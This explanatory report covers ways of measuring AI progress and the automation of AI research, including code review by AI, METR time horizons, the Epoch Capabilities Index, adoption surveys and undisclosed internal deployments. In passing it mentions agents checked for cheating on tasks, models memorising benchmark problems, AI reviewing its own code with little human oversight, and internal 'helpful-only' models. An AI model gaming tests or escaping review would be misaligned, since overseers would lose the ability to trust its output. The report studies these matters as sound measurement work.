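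Research evaluations, which test models on tasks such as replicating a published paper or choosing which idea to try, are a leading indicator of automation in practice. In one test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. But research often lacks the fixed goal and immediate score that this task has. Chan and colleagues conclude that such results can show that automation is getting closer, but not how far away it is.

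Staff surveys, in which researchers estimate how much faster AI makes them, are cheap and cover the messy work that tests leave out. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. There is good reason to be cautious about such estimates, since a METR trial in 2025 found that AI tools slowed experienced software developers down. A later METR trial suggested a speedup but had methodological problems. Surveys can also miss tasks that AI has fully automated, because researchers may stop counting them as part of their job.

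To measure how researchers spend their time, a company would install software that classifies what is on their screens. A shift from writing code to directing and reviewing AI systems would be strong evidence of automation in real work. However, the software cannot record somebody thinking about a problem on a walk, and staff may reasonably object to it. Time use also changes when a company changes its priorities.

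AI companies divide their compute among training, experiments, their own staff's use of AI, and serving customers. If AI agents are doing more of the research, internal use should grow relative to customer use. This split is an imperfect indicator because a more efficient model does the same work with less compute, so the internal share could fall while automation increases. Companies also guard these figures closely.

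The capital share is the simplest to calculate:

capital share = spending on compute for research and development ÷ all spending on research and development

Suppose a company spends $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on staff and everything else, which gives a capital share of 75%. If AI systems replace some of the staff, the share rises. But it also rises, to 83%, if the company keeps all its staff and spends another $4 billion on a bigger training run. The distribution of compute helps tell these cases apart because it shows whether the extra money went to training or to AI agents working inside the company.

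That is why Chan and colleagues want people to read the metrics together. Some combinations reveal risks that neither metric shows alone. For example, if AI systems are playing a larger part in a company's major decisions while reviewers are finding more defects in AI-produced work, the company is depending more on systems that are becoming less reliable.

Even the full set of 14 metrics could understate a sudden change. Suppose AI systems do 90% of research work instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their old pace. Research can then go at most ten times as fast as before. If the AI share rises to 99%, the limit becomes 100 times, so those nine percentage points raise the limit tenfold, as much as the first 90 did. The time needed to run experiments would keep the actual speed well below these limits, but Chan and colleagues also warn that automating the last human bottleneck could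 greatly accelerate progress while barely moving the metrics. They concede that many of the metrics are lagging indicators and that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention.

### Who reviews the code?

Cotra's measure targets one such bottleneck, human code review. It is the fraction of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) that are both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI. Cotra would rather know this than the percentage of code AI writes, which executives like to announce. As long as people have to read every change, their reading speed limits how fast the company can work.

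Evidence from ordinary software companies supports this. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive, but the firms' output rose by less. With AI agents, review was the obstacle. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

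The share of code written by AI is high and still rising. Jacobs, in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, reports that Google's share rose from about 25% in October 2024 to 50% in late 2025 and then 75%. Engineers review that code, so it does not count towards Cotra's measure. Anthropic reported a share of more than 80% of merged code in May 2026. By September its share was above 90%, according to a stock-market filing described in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), an AI-generated brief on a Chinese financial news site.

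Such percentages depend heavily on what they cover. When Anthropic's chief executive said earlier that AI was writing 90% of the code there, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, concluded that this was true of a minority of teams and that the company-wide average was more like 50%. Figures for the amount of code are even harder to interpret. Anthropic said that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The filing gives a figure of more than 45 times for the third quarter. If both numbers measure the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in about three months, which is a good reason to check the definitions before believing it. The company also had an interest in looking productive, since it was preparing to go public (Fortune, 2026).

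Epoch AI, a research organisation, tries to estimate the work behind code. It had three frontier models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to make each of 7,524 changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work estimated to take such an engineer more than 24 hours. This is a better measure of output than counting lines, but it relies on AI judgement and does not show who reviewed the changes.

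There is much less data on reviewing. The most detailed account is *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, who calls Claude the "primary creator and reviewer" of its code. Several AI agents review every pull request. People must approve changes to the most critical code, but elsewhere Anthropic allows some automated approvals and has staff check a sample of them afterwards. If an automated review is enough to count as "mostly reviewed by AI", Anthropic's share on Cotra's measure could be about as high as its share of AI-written code. The share is lower if the measure only counts changes that no person looked at before they went in. Clinton doesn't give that figure for Anthropic, but he reports that the software company Intercom automatically approves 19% of its pull requests.

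Outside the AI companies, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. The figure is a share of respondents, not of code changes, so an organisation that does this once a week counts the same as one that does it all day. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

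A high reading on Cotra's measure would be ambiguous. A company could reach 100% because its AI reviewers are excellent or because it has stopped checking properly, and only 14% of respondents to the same survey said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code. Telling which would require the rate of defects found later, another of Chan and colleagues' metrics. Code is also only part of research, so Cotra wants to know how much authority companies give AI systems over higher-level decisions. Companies publish even less about that than about code review.

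## What do inputs, outputs and impacts each tell us about AI progress?

Analysts can measure AI progress at three stages. Inputs are what goes into AI development: compute, investment, researchers and better algorithms. Outputs are what AI systems can do, such as proving a theorem or repairing a program. Impacts are changes in the world outside the developer, such as revenue, productivity and jobs.

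A company raises money, buys chips, builds data centres, trains a model and tests it. Customers then try the model, reorganise their work around it, and may eventually produce more or employ fewer people. Data centres usually take a year or more to build, and training and testing take months. Customers can start using a new model on the day of its release, but reorganising a large firm can take years. Factories, for example, needed decades to benefit fully from electricity. Inputs therefore give the most warning, and impacts are the best evidence that AI is changing anything.

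More inputs may not lead to better outputs, and better outputs may not lead to larger impacts. A company may use its new chips to serve customers instead of training a better model, or a larger training run may bring little improvement. A capable model may be too expensive to use, or the law may require a person to do the work. A firm may also use AI widely and gain nothing because another part of the business is holding it back. Better algorithms can also make models more capable without any new chips, so flat spending does not prove that progress has stopped.

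### Compute, money and efficiency

Sarma and colleagues report that the compute used to train frontier models has grown by a factor of four to six each year since 2010. The difference between those rates compounds, so three years of growth multiplies compute by 64 at the lower rate and by 216 at the higher one.

Spending has also risen quickly. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure in 2025. According to The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026), first-quarter results put the five largest cloud companies on track for more than $650 billion of capital spending in 2026. Spending has roughly doubled, although the two figures cover slightly different groups of companies and some of the money pays for ordinary computing. By comparison, the most ambitious project of the 1980s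 AI boom, a database of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade.

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure than spending. Researchers usually choose a fixed test score and measure how much training compute a model needs to reach it. If a developer needed 10 trillion trillion operations last year to train a model that scores 70% on some test, and needs only 2.5 trillion trillion this year, efficiency has risen fourfold. Fixing the score separates better methods from bigger training runs, but the result depends on the test, and a developer that trains models specifically for that test will appear more efficient than it is.

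In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied this method to language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is equivalent to a gain of about 2.8 times a year. If training compute also grows fivefold in a year, the combined effect is like having 14 times as much compute with the old methods. If a chip shortage stopped training compute from growing, the 2.8-fold yearly gain would continue, at least until researchers ran short of compute for their experiments.

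AI is now itself an input to AI research, so the number of researchers is a less useful measure than it once was. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, although estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

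### RAND's ratings

The robustness ratings by Sarma and colleagues, which are not ratings of accuracy, cover six signals.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | High | Capability needs compute, but compute alone is not enough |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational and invest too much or too little |
| Forecasts of AGI moving earlier | High | Definitions vary, and the groups of forecasters are biased |
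| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | They may fail if model designs, training methods or tests change |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | The methods have no track record, and small changes in assumptions move the date a lot |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Disciplines disagree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

Scaling laws describe how a model's error, usually in predicting text, falls as developers add compute and data. Each doubling of compute reduces the error by about the same fraction. If that fraction were 5%, ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the compute, would reduce the error by 40%. Steady improvement therefore requires inputs to keep multiplying. Nobody has a reliable formula for using this error to predict whether a model can do a practical job, such as running an accounts department.

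The high rating for investment looks generous. Sarma and colleagues themselves note that the firms investing the most often make the boldest forecasts, and that a firm may spend heavily only because it fears falling behind a competitor. Forecasters also look at compute and investment when they revise their dates, and investors read the forecasts. The three signals with high ratings could therefore all rise because of one shared belief. An analyst who multiplied their likelihood ratios as if they were independent would become far too confident.

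Output measures, unlike any of the six signals, directly measure what AI systems can do, but only under the conditions of the test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of its index of AI capabilities.

### Revenue and business adoption

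Revenue is the earliest impact to appear in company accounts. The Next Web reports that revenue grew 63% at Google's cloud business and 28% at Amazon's in the first quarter of 2026. Those sales include ordinary web hosting, as well as computing power that AI developers rent to train their models, so part of the growth reflects spending on an input. Even sales of finished AI products show only that customers expect a benefit.

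Adoption figures depend on how much use counts as adoption. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Almost nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function, though use by a single team could be enough to count. Among organisations using AI, 44% were expanding it across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, the share expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40%, but among smaller companies it stayed at about 22%.

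Eighty percent of respondents who used AI at work said it had made them more productive. More than 40% of those who answered that question were top executives, whose work may not resemble their employees'. People are also poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, which is the main reason to run experiments.

### Why METR's two trials disagree

METR's trials are the best-known experiments on experienced programmers. Developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

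METR (2026) began a second trial that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out the possibility that AI had no effect.

Better tools probably explain part of the change, but the second trial also had a selection problem that grew as the tools became more popular. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse.

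Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI halves the time for 30 of them and makes no difference to the other 70, so it saves 15% overall. If the developer keeps those 30 tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates of the time saved are probably too low. Some developers also ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

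METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids some of these problems, because participants could not hold back tasks and none had to work without AI. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People using Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the pilot measures the gain from one model to the next, not the gain from using AI at all, and one well-defined task cannot represent a researcher's whole job.

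### From faster coding to products and jobs

A trial of single tasks cannot show whether a firm produces more. Chen and Stratton come closer to measuring this by comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all, before and after each adoption. After firms adopted AI agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The number of completed pieces of work rose only slightly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

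This design assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar paths. If fast-growing firms tend to buy new tools first, the study will overstate AI's effect on growth. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depended largely on how long each firm's legal and security checks took, which is plausible but hard to prove.

AI made early progress in software engineering, so white-collar job losses might be expected to appear there first. The study found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents, and it rules out a fall of more than 2.9% in their total employment. The estimate for engineers alone is much less precise and is consistent with a fall of up to 13.8%. The data end in March 2026, so they provide little evidence about the effects of later models.

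Managers have so far expected more job losses than they have seen. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce over the following year, but in 2026, 14% reported that it had. The share expecting cuts over the next year has still risen to 39%. Both the expectations and the reports rely on managers to judge whether AI is the cause. A firm may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and it may not count a graduate it never hired as a job lost to AI.

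### Hard mathematics and flat profits in 2026

Experts wrote the research-level problems in the FrontierMath benchmark to stay difficult for much longer than ordinary test questions. When Epoch AI released it in November 2024, leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues still listed FrontierMath among the tests on which frontier models were well below expert level, but scores rose steeply during the year.

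McKinsey's surveys show no matching rise in profits. In 2026, 37% of respondents credited AI with any of their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025.

The 37% is a share of organisations, so it would not change if a firm's profit from AI tripled. But the share that credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its value significant was also flat, at about 6%. That makes it less likely that large gains were hidden inside the 37%.

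People who expect rapid transformation can explain the flat profits as a delay. Firms pay for software, training and reorganisation before they benefit, so AI may reduce profits at first. Gains may also stay small while people must check every step, then grow quickly once AI can do whole jobs. In the interview that Mogensen and Stockton summarise, Cotra expects AI to outperform the best human experts at every remote computer task by the early 2030s. She would look for the first signs in AI companies' productivity, not in ordinary firms' profits.

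Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they give two reasons why profits might not follow. First, the pace of AI's effects depends more on human and organisational change than on capability. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the spread of AI lags decades behind its invention in many areas, partly for safety reasons. Second, there is a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers, such as mathematics problems, and open-ended work. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

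Both camps would have predicted flat profits in mid-2026, so the 37% is weak evidence for either. A better test is whether large gains spread to firms that have not reorganised. Almost three-quarters of the organisations in McKinsey's 6% had fundamentally redesigned their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. Kapoor and his colleagues should expect that gap to persist even as models improve. If AI can soon take over whole jobs with little help, firms that buy it without reorganising should start to report large gains too. The current gap does not prove that redesign causes profit, since successful firms can more easily afford to reorganise.

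The 6% figure could serve as a signpost. Suppose an analyst thinks it has a 50% chance of doubling by the 2028 survey if transformation is rapid, and a 10% chance if institutions set the pace. These invented numbers give a likelihood ratio of 5 for doubling. An analyst who initially gives rapid transformation a 30% probability would raise it to 68% if the figure doubled and lower it to 19% if it did not.

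Profits could stay flat because of the "chasm" between checkable and open-ended work or because firms are slow to use AI, so testing for the chasm requires a different measure. If reviewers began accepting research papers by AI agents as often as papers by people, without knowing who wrote them, the chasm would have narrowed considerably. Firms could still take years to make use of the new capabilities.

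## How do public trackers measure AI progress?

Signposts like these are useful only if someone keeps measuring them. In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, started *AI Progress Measurement*, which collected published results on dozens of problems, such as recognising images and playing video games, and charted each problem separately. Its contributors stopped updating it within a few years. Papers with Code, a larger site with a similar aim, took in some of the data, but its owner, Meta, closed it in 2025.

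A chart of a single benchmark is useful only for a short time. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and scores on a saturated test can't be compared directly with scores on the next, harder test. A tracker that covers a longer period therefore needs some way to compare a model tested in 2023 with one tested in 2026.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

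Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Models aren't all tested on the same benchmarks, so the index uses the benchmarks they share to compare the rest. If one model has scores on benchmarks A and B, and another has scores on B and C, their scores on B help show how hard A and C are relative to each other.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses an approach similar to item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. In the current version, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. Epoch AI assumes that they are related like this:

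expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the expected score changes on either side of that point. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of known scores, and publishes a 90% interval for each model. The formula has no natural units, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

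One extra ECI point corresponds to a larger score gain on some benchmarks than on others. The puzzle set ARC-AGI and the machine-learning test WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. For a model scoring about 50%, one extra point adds about five percentage points on ARC-AGI and two on WeirdML. Fourteen extra points would raise its score to 95% on ARC-AGI but only 75% on WeirdML.

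According to Epoch, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, up from the previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. That five-point gain equals roughly four months of progress at the earlier rate. Within about a week, Hong reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

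The formula also shows why a saturated benchmark measures differences between models poorly. A model at 169 should score about 99.3% on ARC-AGI and a model at 174 about 99.8%, so on a test of 100 puzzles they would differ by half a puzzle, which is less than the effect of one mistake in the answer key. Epoch therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

With a fixed number of questions, test designers have to trade precision against range. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that 1,000 questions of similar difficulty measure a narrow range of ability precisely, while 1,000 of very different difficulty measure a wide range with more noise. The ECI covers a wide range by linking many tests, which works only as long as people keep writing harder ones.

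### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI progress in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR began with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically. It paid skilled professionals to attempt them, usually about four times per task, and defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long, because the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4 is 2. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks in the version METR used until autumn 2026. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of these tasks and used an expert's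 figure instead.

An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR's reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a curve to the results:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and p is the agent's chance of completing it. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% horizons are the values of t at which p is 50% and 80%.

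GPT-5 provides a worked example. METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) relates in *tdko's Shortform*. At 50% the left side of the formula is 0, and at 80% it is ln 4, or about 1.39. Getting from 137 minutes down to 25 takes about 2.45 halvings, so β is 1.39/2.45, or about 0.57. The curve then gives the chance of success for any other length:

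| Human time for the task | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 16 hours | 17% |

The same curve gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to estimate them, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* addresses two common misreadings of these numbers. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

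### When models outrun the tasks

In December 2025, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (*Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*). The estimate for its successor, Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 hours to 66 hours, or 5.5 times the estimate.

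The interval is lopsided because METR had too few tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't do. Cotra (2026) says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model completed 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Easy tasks don't help find the upper limit. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that the model's 98% success rate on 82 tasks of under four minutes added almost no information.

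Small choices in the analysis also matter more when so few tasks are informative. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on those of earlier models. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

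The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, and *You're gonna need a bigger boat* asks why METR hadn't written more. A commenter replied that even the existing, incomplete set of human times took several researcher-years to collect. Longer tasks take more work to time. Four attempts at each of 100 40-hour tasks would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work, and METR gets no usable completion time from a failed attempt.

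METR published a larger set of tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the old set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Over the whole period covered by METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubled every 196 days, or grew about 3.6-fold a year.

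METR's time horizon trend is better established than any single point on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a horizon of 40 hours, or a working week, could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make those tasks look too short and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

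### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, runs its own tests and averages the results into an index. Its staff choose the tests and their weights, whereas the ECI estimates each test's difficulty from the data. Version 4.0 of the index, from January 2026, averaged ten tests in four equally weighted groups: agents, coding, general ability and scientific reasoning.

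The weights can determine which model ranks first. Suppose one model scores 80 on agents and coding and 50 on the other two groups, while a second scores 60 on agents and coding and 75 on the others. With equal weights, the second model leads by 67.5 to 65. If agents and coding count for 30% each and the others for 20% each, the first model leads by 68 to 66. Neither set of weights is wrong, but a company that wants a coding agent should prefer different weights from a university that wants a science tutor.

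When a test saturates, Artificial Analysis replaces it. Version 4.0 of its index dropped three well-known tests, including the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and the best score fell from 73 to about 50 although no model had become worse. The index therefore works well for comparing current models but badly for tracking progress over several years.

By November 2026 the index used nine sets of tests, and Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 65. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that the model took an average of 45 minutes and cost an average of $26.54 per task. A customer who needs an answer within a minute may be better off with a faster model that ranks lower.

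### Yearly reports and incident counts

Stanford University's AI Index is a yearly report, first published in 2017, that compiles data from other sources on research, investment, test results, policy and public opinion. It is useful for following slow trends and for checking whether a striking figure is out of line with other data. It is a poor source of early warning because a model released just after one edition may not be covered until the next, a year later, when several newer models may have replaced it.

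The 2025 edition also reported 233 AI incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The count comes from the AI Incident Database, whose editors collect reports, many of them news stories, of harm or near-harm involving AI systems. It depends on how many incidents people report as well as how many happen. If 1,000 incidents happened in each of two years, but the share reported rose from 15% to 23%, the count would rise from 150 to 230. The database also groups reports of the same event, so a chatbot error that affects a million people may count the same as one that affects a single family. The database is better for finding kinds of failure that nobody has tested for than for measuring how fast harm is growing.

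### How the trackers compare

| Tracker | Coverage | Delay | Independence | Revision | Saturated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many subjects, patchier for small models | Often days | Non-profit, though OpenAI funded one of its tests | New results can shift old scores | Keeps them, but they barely separate top models |
| METR's time horizon | Mainly software, machine learning and security | At least one to two weeks, often longer | Non-profit that needs developers' help for early access | Logs corrections and changes of task set | Adds longer tasks |
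| Artificial Analysis | Nine sets of tests | Often days | Commercial firm that runs its own tests | New versions break the series | Replaces them |
| AI Index | Research, money, policy and capability | Up to a year or more | University institute using others' data | New edition each year | Adds newer tests alongside them |
| AI Incident Database | Reported harms | Depends on who reports them, and when | Non-profit using mainly public reports | Can add old incidents later | Does not use tests |

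METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. In the summer of 2026, the chart still had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A model may be missing only because METR's staff were busy.

An evaluator can also be only partly independent of the developer whose model it tests. For its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mainly on one research task and on information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR discloses this arrangement at the top of the page.

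### Why two trackers can rank the same models differently

In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon METR had published, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked above it on the ECI. Two months later, METR measured Gemini 3 Pro's time horizon at about four hours, still shorter than Opus 4.5's.

Chance could explain some of this, because METR's intervals for the two models overlapped widely. But the trackers also measure different things. METR gives agents long technical jobs, while the ECI also includes many tests of mathematics, knowledge and visual puzzles. Epoch's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that, after overall ability, the biggest difference between models was that some were relatively good at agent tasks and others at vision and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models were relatively good at agent tasks, which gave the pattern its name, so a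 tracker made up mostly of such tasks will tend to favour them.

The two trackers' results match more closely on the speed of progress than on the ranking of models. *METR Time Horizons* notes that both show progress becoming about twice as fast from 2024. The acceleration is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one set of tasks, although developers were training their models heavily on mathematics and programming, skills that raise scores on both trackers.

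### Is one number enough?

The "Claudiness" finding complicates the use of any composite score. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that putting people and AI models on a single scale works especially badly, because some tests are trivial for people but hard for models. It estimates four separate abilities instead. This matters to security analysts because a model could gain ten points on the ECI through better mathematics or better hacking, and they couldn't tell which from the score alone.

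*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* criticises the ECI's scale by comparing it to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine how far apart the scores are. A rise from 130 to 150 need not be the same practical gain as a rise from 150 to 170. A steady rise of 14 points a year is therefore weak evidence that AI's usefulness is growing steadily.

Epoch AI calls its work "just an early attempt" and wants better checks that scores from different sources are comparable. It also provides a chart that converts any Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) value into expected scores on each benchmark, so the points have a concrete meaning, but only in terms of those tests.

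A composite index also inherits the flaws of its components. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report First Key Update*, cite an analysis in which models reproduced up to 35% of the text of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, compared with 18% for similar tests. This suggests the models had seen the problems in training. An index that includes such a test will count memorization as capability, even if no developer meant to game it.

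### Does a longer horizon mean more useful work?

Time horizons have a more intuitive unit than the ECI, but equal proportional increases don't represent equal progress there either. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to METR's data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential trend, but some early doublings represented less progress than later ones.

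A larger objection is the gap between tidy tests and real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts ECI scores into estimated time horizons and compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's other figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

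Those ratios partly reflect the conversion, since Naam compares the companies' data with horizons extrapolated from another index rather than measured by METR. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But a gap of more than thirtyfold is too large to ignore, and a 40-hour horizon is not good evidence that a model can be trusted with a week of ordinary work.

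METR itself had warned against that reading. It reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check is used. It also compares a horizon to what a new hire or freelancer could do, because its professionals came to each task without the background knowledge of someone already on the project. METR's David Rein said of the width of the intervals, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it", according to Understanding AI.

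METR's November update began to test messier work directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kapoor, one of the three researchers who described the "growing chasm", welcomed the change but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. Tasks like these need human judges, so they are slower and more expensive to score than code, which can be tested by running it.

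## What can outsiders learn when AI companies disclose little?

Most trackers score models already released, so they miss models that companies use only internally. Companies also rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model or how much of their research is now done by AI systems. Outsiders can estimate some of this from satellite images, building permits, company accounts and research papers. These sources are fairly good for estimating how much hardware exists, but much worse for working out what companies do with it.

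### Models the public cannot use yet

Developers have working models well before the public does. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes before it released GPT-4 in 2023. If METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as it has recently, a model six months ahead of the public one could complete tasks about three times as long.

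The date on which outside testers received a model gives a minimum for how long the company had it before release. However, many companies never say how long the testing lasted, and the testers' version may differ from the released one. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen) lists the known cases. Staff may be using the model throughout the testing period. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its staff used the Mythos model widely late in its development. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 also appear to have had internal users before release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal paper that has since been updated.

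Internal versions can also do things that public ones cannot. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions, designed to comply with any request, and may let an internal system run code on company servers (*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, 2026). Testing the public chatbot therefore gives only weak evidence about what the internal system could do.

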